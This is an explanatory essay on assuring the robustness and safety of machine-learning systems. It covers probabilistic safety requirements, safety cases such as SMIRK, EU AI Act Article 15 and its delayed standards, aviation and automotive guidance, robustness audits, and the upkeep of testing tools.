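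Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses such a requirement as a set of assumptions *A*, a guarantee *G* and a minimum acceptable probability *AC*. In the notation used earlier for a model *f* and an input *x*, it becomes:

$$P\big(G(x,f(x))\;\big|\;A(x)\big)\ge AC$$

In other words, when the assumptions hold, the guarantee must hold at least that often. The assumptions should specify the object, the condition and its severity. Burton points out that a measured failure rate only approximates the real one, because nobody knows exactly how often each input occurs in use. A requirement should therefore also state how much confidence the test must provide.

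Here is an invented set for a car approaching a pedestrian at 50 km/h. The guarantee is that the car stops before touching the person. The number of runs in the last column comes from the same 3/*n* bound used for Waymo's cars.

| Input | Object | Condition | Severity | Threshold | Test for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Adult or child in everyday clothes | Dry road, daylight | In view from at least 40 m | 99.9% of approaches | 3,000 runs, no failures |
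| Noisy | The same | Fog | Visibility down to 60 m | 99% | 300 runs, no failures |
| Novel | Person in an outfit absent from training | Dry road, daylight | Outfits chosen by an outside team | 95% | 60 outfits, no failures |
| Adversarial | Adult in a printed jacket | Attacker has a copy of the detector | Best pattern found in 200 hours of work | 90% | 30 runs, no failures |

The novel test needs a different outfit for each run, since sixty runs with one construction worker would provide little evidence about other clothes. In the adversarial test, the 95% applies only to the pattern the testers found, and a more skilled attacker might find a better one. The requirement therefore has to state the attacker's knowledge and effort. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) likewise recommends that requirements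 specify how a model should respond to attacks.

Even the strictest of these thresholds is far less strict than one failure in a billion. Demonstrating that rate in the same way would take three billion successful runs.

### Argument or persuasion

Hawkins and colleagues adopt a definition that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Critics object to "compelling" because people who set out to write a compelling case tend to collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached, and a long, orderly document can make weak evidence look strong.

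The SMIRK case gives this criticism some support. The limit on failed runs rose from 1% to 3% between the specification and the test, and the team checked the results for the child against the requirements but not those for the construction worker. These may be oversights, but someone trying to show that SMIRK was unsafe would probably have started with its 2,600 misses on the worker.

The defence of an explicit argument is that critics can examine it. Outsiders can find these faults because Borg and colleagues published their requirements, assumptions and counts, whereas an overall accuracy of 94.4% would have hidden them. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, accept that some uncertainty will always remain, and argue that developers should keep reviewing a safety case so that readers can tell how strong its claims are.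 Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, want the safety case for an automated vehicle to include a separate argument that the case's reasoning is sound.

This reply is convincing only if someone independent reads the case and has a reason to look for faults. A company that keeps its case private could give a second team the same data and ask it to argue that the system is unsafe.

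### Newer safety cases

Several later works extend the approach to other kinds of system. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) offers reusable safety arguments for SimLingo, which uses a single model to turn images and language into driving actions. For general-purpose AI, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites templates for "inability arguments", which are arguments that a model cannot do a particular kind of harm.

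Other work holds that a safety case must change while the system is in use. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) links confidence in each safety claim for a self-parking car to the car's operating conditions and to evidence about the model. A similar link in SMIRK could lower confidence in its braking when fog sets in.

New hazards can also appear after release. Paterson and colleagues describe an AMLAS safety case for software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Once the software was in clinical use, a hazard emerged that the original analysis had not included. The software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team returned to the first stage and reassessed the hazards.

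## What laws, standards and auditors require

SMIRK's developers chose their own performance limits. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, largely leaves that choice with developers too. Its main technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no numbers.

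### Article 15 and the four kinds of input

The duties in the European Commission's *Article 15* correspond to the four kinds of input as follows:

| Input | Duty |
|---|---|
| Clean | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, keep it throughout the system's life, and state it in the instructions |
| Noisy | Be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment |
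| Novel | None stated separately |
| Adversarial | Resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change the system's use, outputs or performance |

The duty to state accuracy gives users limited information because the figure depends on the test data. The pneumonia model trained on X-rays from two hospitals scored much higher on pooled X-rays from those hospitals than on X-rays from Indiana, and Article 15 does not specify which score a developer should publish. Article 13 helps by requiring the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect performance.

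Article 15 clearly covers noisy inputs from a broken sensor. Its coverage of fog is less clear, because fog is not an error or a fault in the ordinary sense, though a lawyer could call it an inconsistency in the environment. The article suggests redundancy as a remedy, including backup and fail-safe plans. Backups help only if they do not all fail together, as the calculation with six detectors and one fog bank showed.

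Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a sepsis model's alerts might lead doctors to order antibiotics. If the model then retrained on those hospital records, it could learn to treat the antibiotics as a sign of sepsis.

Article 15 covers novel inputs less clearly than the other kinds, because an input such as a sharp X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital contains no error and is not an attack. The best argument that the article covers such inputs is that it requires systems to perform consistently throughout their life. Article 10 of the Act also requires training and test data to reflect the setting where the system is meant to work. That should make fewer inputs novel, but neither article specifies what the system must do when it receives one. A requirement to detect unfamiliar inputs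 and use a fallback would fill this gap.

The text is most specific about attacks. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Requiring detection and response as well as prevention is realistic, since no known defence stops every adversarial example.

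Researchers usually call resistance to adversarial examples "robustness", but Article 15 of the EU AI Act puts it under cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions on both. The classification matters in practice because, under a 2026 amendment, a system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. An assessor therefore needs to check that the declaration covers adversarial examples as well as conventional threats such as stolen passwords.

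Article 15 of the EU AI Act gives no rule for trading off the duties it imposes. For example, the most attack-resistant CIFAR-10 classifier is less accurate on clean images than the best undefended one. A developer could argue that either classifier balances accuracy and security appropriately, depending on how likely an attack is.

### Later dates and limited fines

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), citing delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A chest X-ray classifier sold as a medical device would normally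 fall under the later date.

A company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

This exemption gives companies a reason to release a model early and then leave it unchanged. That is a poor incentive because the model may need retraining as hospitals' scanners and patients change. The strength of this incentive will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change. There is a good technical argument that it should, since networks trained on the same data can behave differently at a new hospital.

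The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The exception is important because without it, a developer could exclude a system whose failure is dangerous by describing its purpose as convenience.

A company that breaches Article 15 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including the new category of "small mid-caps", the lower figure applies, so a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would risk at most €3 million. American regulators, by contrast, have acted on Waymo's failures mainly through recalls.

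### The missing robustness standard

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and its *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately among the areas to cover. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. For some products, companies can rely on these standards instead of having an outside body assess the system, so a system's weaknesses could go unchecked if the standard is inadequate.

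EN 18286, the first standard written for the Act, covers quality management, or how an organisation runs its work. A company could have excellent procedures for recording test results and still have a model that fails in fog. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it became applicable on 14 October.

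The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is at an earlier stage. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that the draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date. Standards for risk management and data quality were also still in development in July.

The status of a robustness standard is harder to establish. An early data sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a draft called prEN 18229-2 on "Accuracy and robustness". In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed a draft on transparency under the same number. It included a draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems, but no general standard for accuracy or robustness. It named only 17 of the 35 documents in development, so a general standard may be among the other 18.

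The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 describes methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Developers can use these methods now, but following the series does not by itself give them the legal presumption of conformity.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by letting AI standards skip the final formal vote if the earlier round of comments had a positive outcome. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. When a standard skips the vote, any comments from that round have to wait for the next version. If a commenter pointed out that a robustness test missed an important kind of noise, companies could be using the flawed test for some time before it was corrected.

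### Cars, aircraft and machinery

Article 15 does not apply directly to Tesla's cars, Waymo's taxis or ACAS Xu. Cars and aircraft fall under their own sectors' laws, which are meant to include corresponding requirements "in due course". For aircraft, the amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules. The amendment also moved machinery into this group, but the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

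Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act, but the Commission can limit individual duties, including those in Article 15, where medical law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

DO-178C, the aviation industry's 2011 standard for ordinary software, defines robustness as the extent to which software keeps working correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. Engineers test for this with inputs such as values outside the permitted range. For the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, one such input could be a negative distance to the other aircraft. This method is much less useful for camera images, because even a photograph of thick fog contains only valid pixel values.

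*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that learned software needs different evidence from ordinary software because its behavior is determined largely by data rather than by written instructions. Reading the code therefore reveals little about what a learned component will do. The group, which included specialists from Airbus, Renault and the French railway company SNCF, treats robustness as one of seven main challenges for certification and leaves out cybersecurity.

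The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. Under the guidance, a model is stable if small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, and robust if it performs acceptably in adverse conditions, such as rare or unfamiliar inputs. Applicants have to provide evidence of both. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal rules and guidance for trustworthy AI.

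SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing machine-learned components in aircraft. It was still a draft in 2025.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary form of standard. This PAS addresses a gap that Salay and colleagues found in ISO 26262, which assumes that every component has a full specification. ISO/PAS 8800 treats robustness as one of several properties that matter for safety. Developers derive the AI component's requirements from the vehicle's, provide evidence about the data and the tests, and combine that evidence in an argument like SMIRK's.

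Like Article 15, EASA's guidance and ISO/PAS 8800 set no general pass mark for robustness and leave the developer to propose one. But they call for more detail about the evidence than Article 15 does, and they focus on the operating domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer says the system will work. A regulator can then at least ask whether the tests covered those conditions.

### What an audit can conclude

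An auditor has to decide whether the evidence supports the developer's claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, October 2026) sets out what any method for doing this should include. The researchers drew 43 requirements from 74 papers, which they selected from 2,890 records, and asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% expressed agreement or strong agreement. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on outside suppliers and components.

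Robustness is specific to a condition. If a classifier keeps a required accuracy under a stated amount of random noise, an auditor can't conclude that it will also be accurate in fog, at a new hospital or under attack. The Patch Gaussian training method, for instance, lost most of its benefit on corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C.

Related evidence still has some value under this principle. AugMix kept more than half of its gain on the same dissimilar corruptions, so a good result on one kind of corruption can raise an auditor's confidence about another. But an auditor needs a direct test before accepting a claim about the second kind, so a single "robustness score" in the documentation should not be enough for Article 15.

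What an auditor can test also depends on access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs.
- With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's parameters and internal values.
- With outside-the-box access, the auditor may also see code, data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

An auditor with only black-box access to a classifier could run AutoAttack's gradient-free attack but not its gradient-based attacks, so a pass would be weaker evidence of robustness than the same score on the full test. The auditor would also need the training data, or a good description of it, to judge whether a test input was novel.

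The practitioners' approval is modest support for the list, because most of the requirements are sensible and agreeing with them in a survey is easy. An audit team with two weeks and a limited budget has to decide which of the 44 to leave out. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits. A useful trial would give a model with known faults to two teams, one with the list and one without, and compare how many faults each found.

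### Testing tools that fall out of date

Auditors and developers often rely on free, open-source programs to run attacks or add noise. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) found 28 such tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 21 January 2026, five were active, 22 had gone at least 180 days without a change to their main version, and one had been made read-only by its owner. CleverHans, one of the best known, was inactive even though more than 6,400 users had marked it as a favourite.

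To estimate how long tools stay active, the researchers could not simply average their lifetimes, because the five active ones had not yet stopped. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each tool for as long as it has been observed:

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

*S(t)* is the estimated chance that a tool is still active at age *t*. At each age *tᵢ* when some tools stop, *nᵢ* is the number under observation just beforehand and *dᵢ* is the number that stop. Suppose one of ten tools stops after a year, so the estimate is 90%. Two others are too new to have reached their second year, which leaves seven under observation. If one of those seven stops at two years, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 6/7, or 77%.

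The real tools had an estimated 92% chance of still being active after one year and a 30% chance after five. Half became inactive within about three years and five months. A medical device may stay in use for much longer, so its manufacturer should expect to replace some testing tools during the device's life.

An inactive tool can still be useful. A program that adds a fixed amount of blur may be finished, and leaving it unchanged makes old results easier to reproduce. But an attack tool that lacks recent attacks can make a weak defence look strong. Old tools may also stop working with new versions of the software used to build models. Most of the 28 tools focus on attacks that alter a model's inputs, and support for language models and for models that combine pictures and text is more limited.

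The researchers recommend recording the exact version of each tool and of the software it depends on. An auditor could then repeat the original test and also run a newer attack to see whether the conclusion still holds.

### Flexible wording or fixed thresholds

One argument for flexible wording is that errors have different consequences in different uses. A crop classifier that wrongly flags a healthy field causes an unnecessary review, while a braking system that brakes for no reason can cause a crash. A single accuracy threshold for both would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Another argument is that fixed requirements become outdated. A test with twenty attack steps was demanding in 2017, but by 2020 researchers regarded the much harsher AutoAttack as a minimum.

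A law with a fixed pass mark for small attacks could favour the worse system, as a leaderboard with a single attack size can. It could approve a classifier that fails badly under slightly larger attacks and ban a safer one. It would also give developers a strong reason to train for the legal test and neglect everything else.

The main argument for thresholds is that a developer cannot adjust them after seeing the results. SMIRK passed only because its developers judged it against a looser limit on failed runs than the one in their specification. A regulator enforcing the original limit would have failed it. With thresholds, small companies also know what they have to achieve, and regulators can act before an accident. A word like "appropriate" may have no clear meaning until a court interprets it after someone has been hurt.

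European rules for large aeroplanes require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", and the accompanying guidance defines this as a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Specialists can revise the guidance while the legal wording stays the same for decades. European standards could likewise set numerical limits for Article 15 of the EU AI Act, with separate limits for each product and kind of input.

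If AI standards contained pass marks, the committees that write them would have a great deal of power over how much risk the public bears. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Pass marks would make her request even more important.

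A tester would also have to be able to check the numbers, and nobody can run enough tests to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion. As attacks improve, the committee would have to assume that attackers know more and put in more effort. Novel inputs are the hardest to write a standard for, because developers could train on any published list of unfamiliar conditions. An outside tester would have to choose the conditions and keep them secret until the test.
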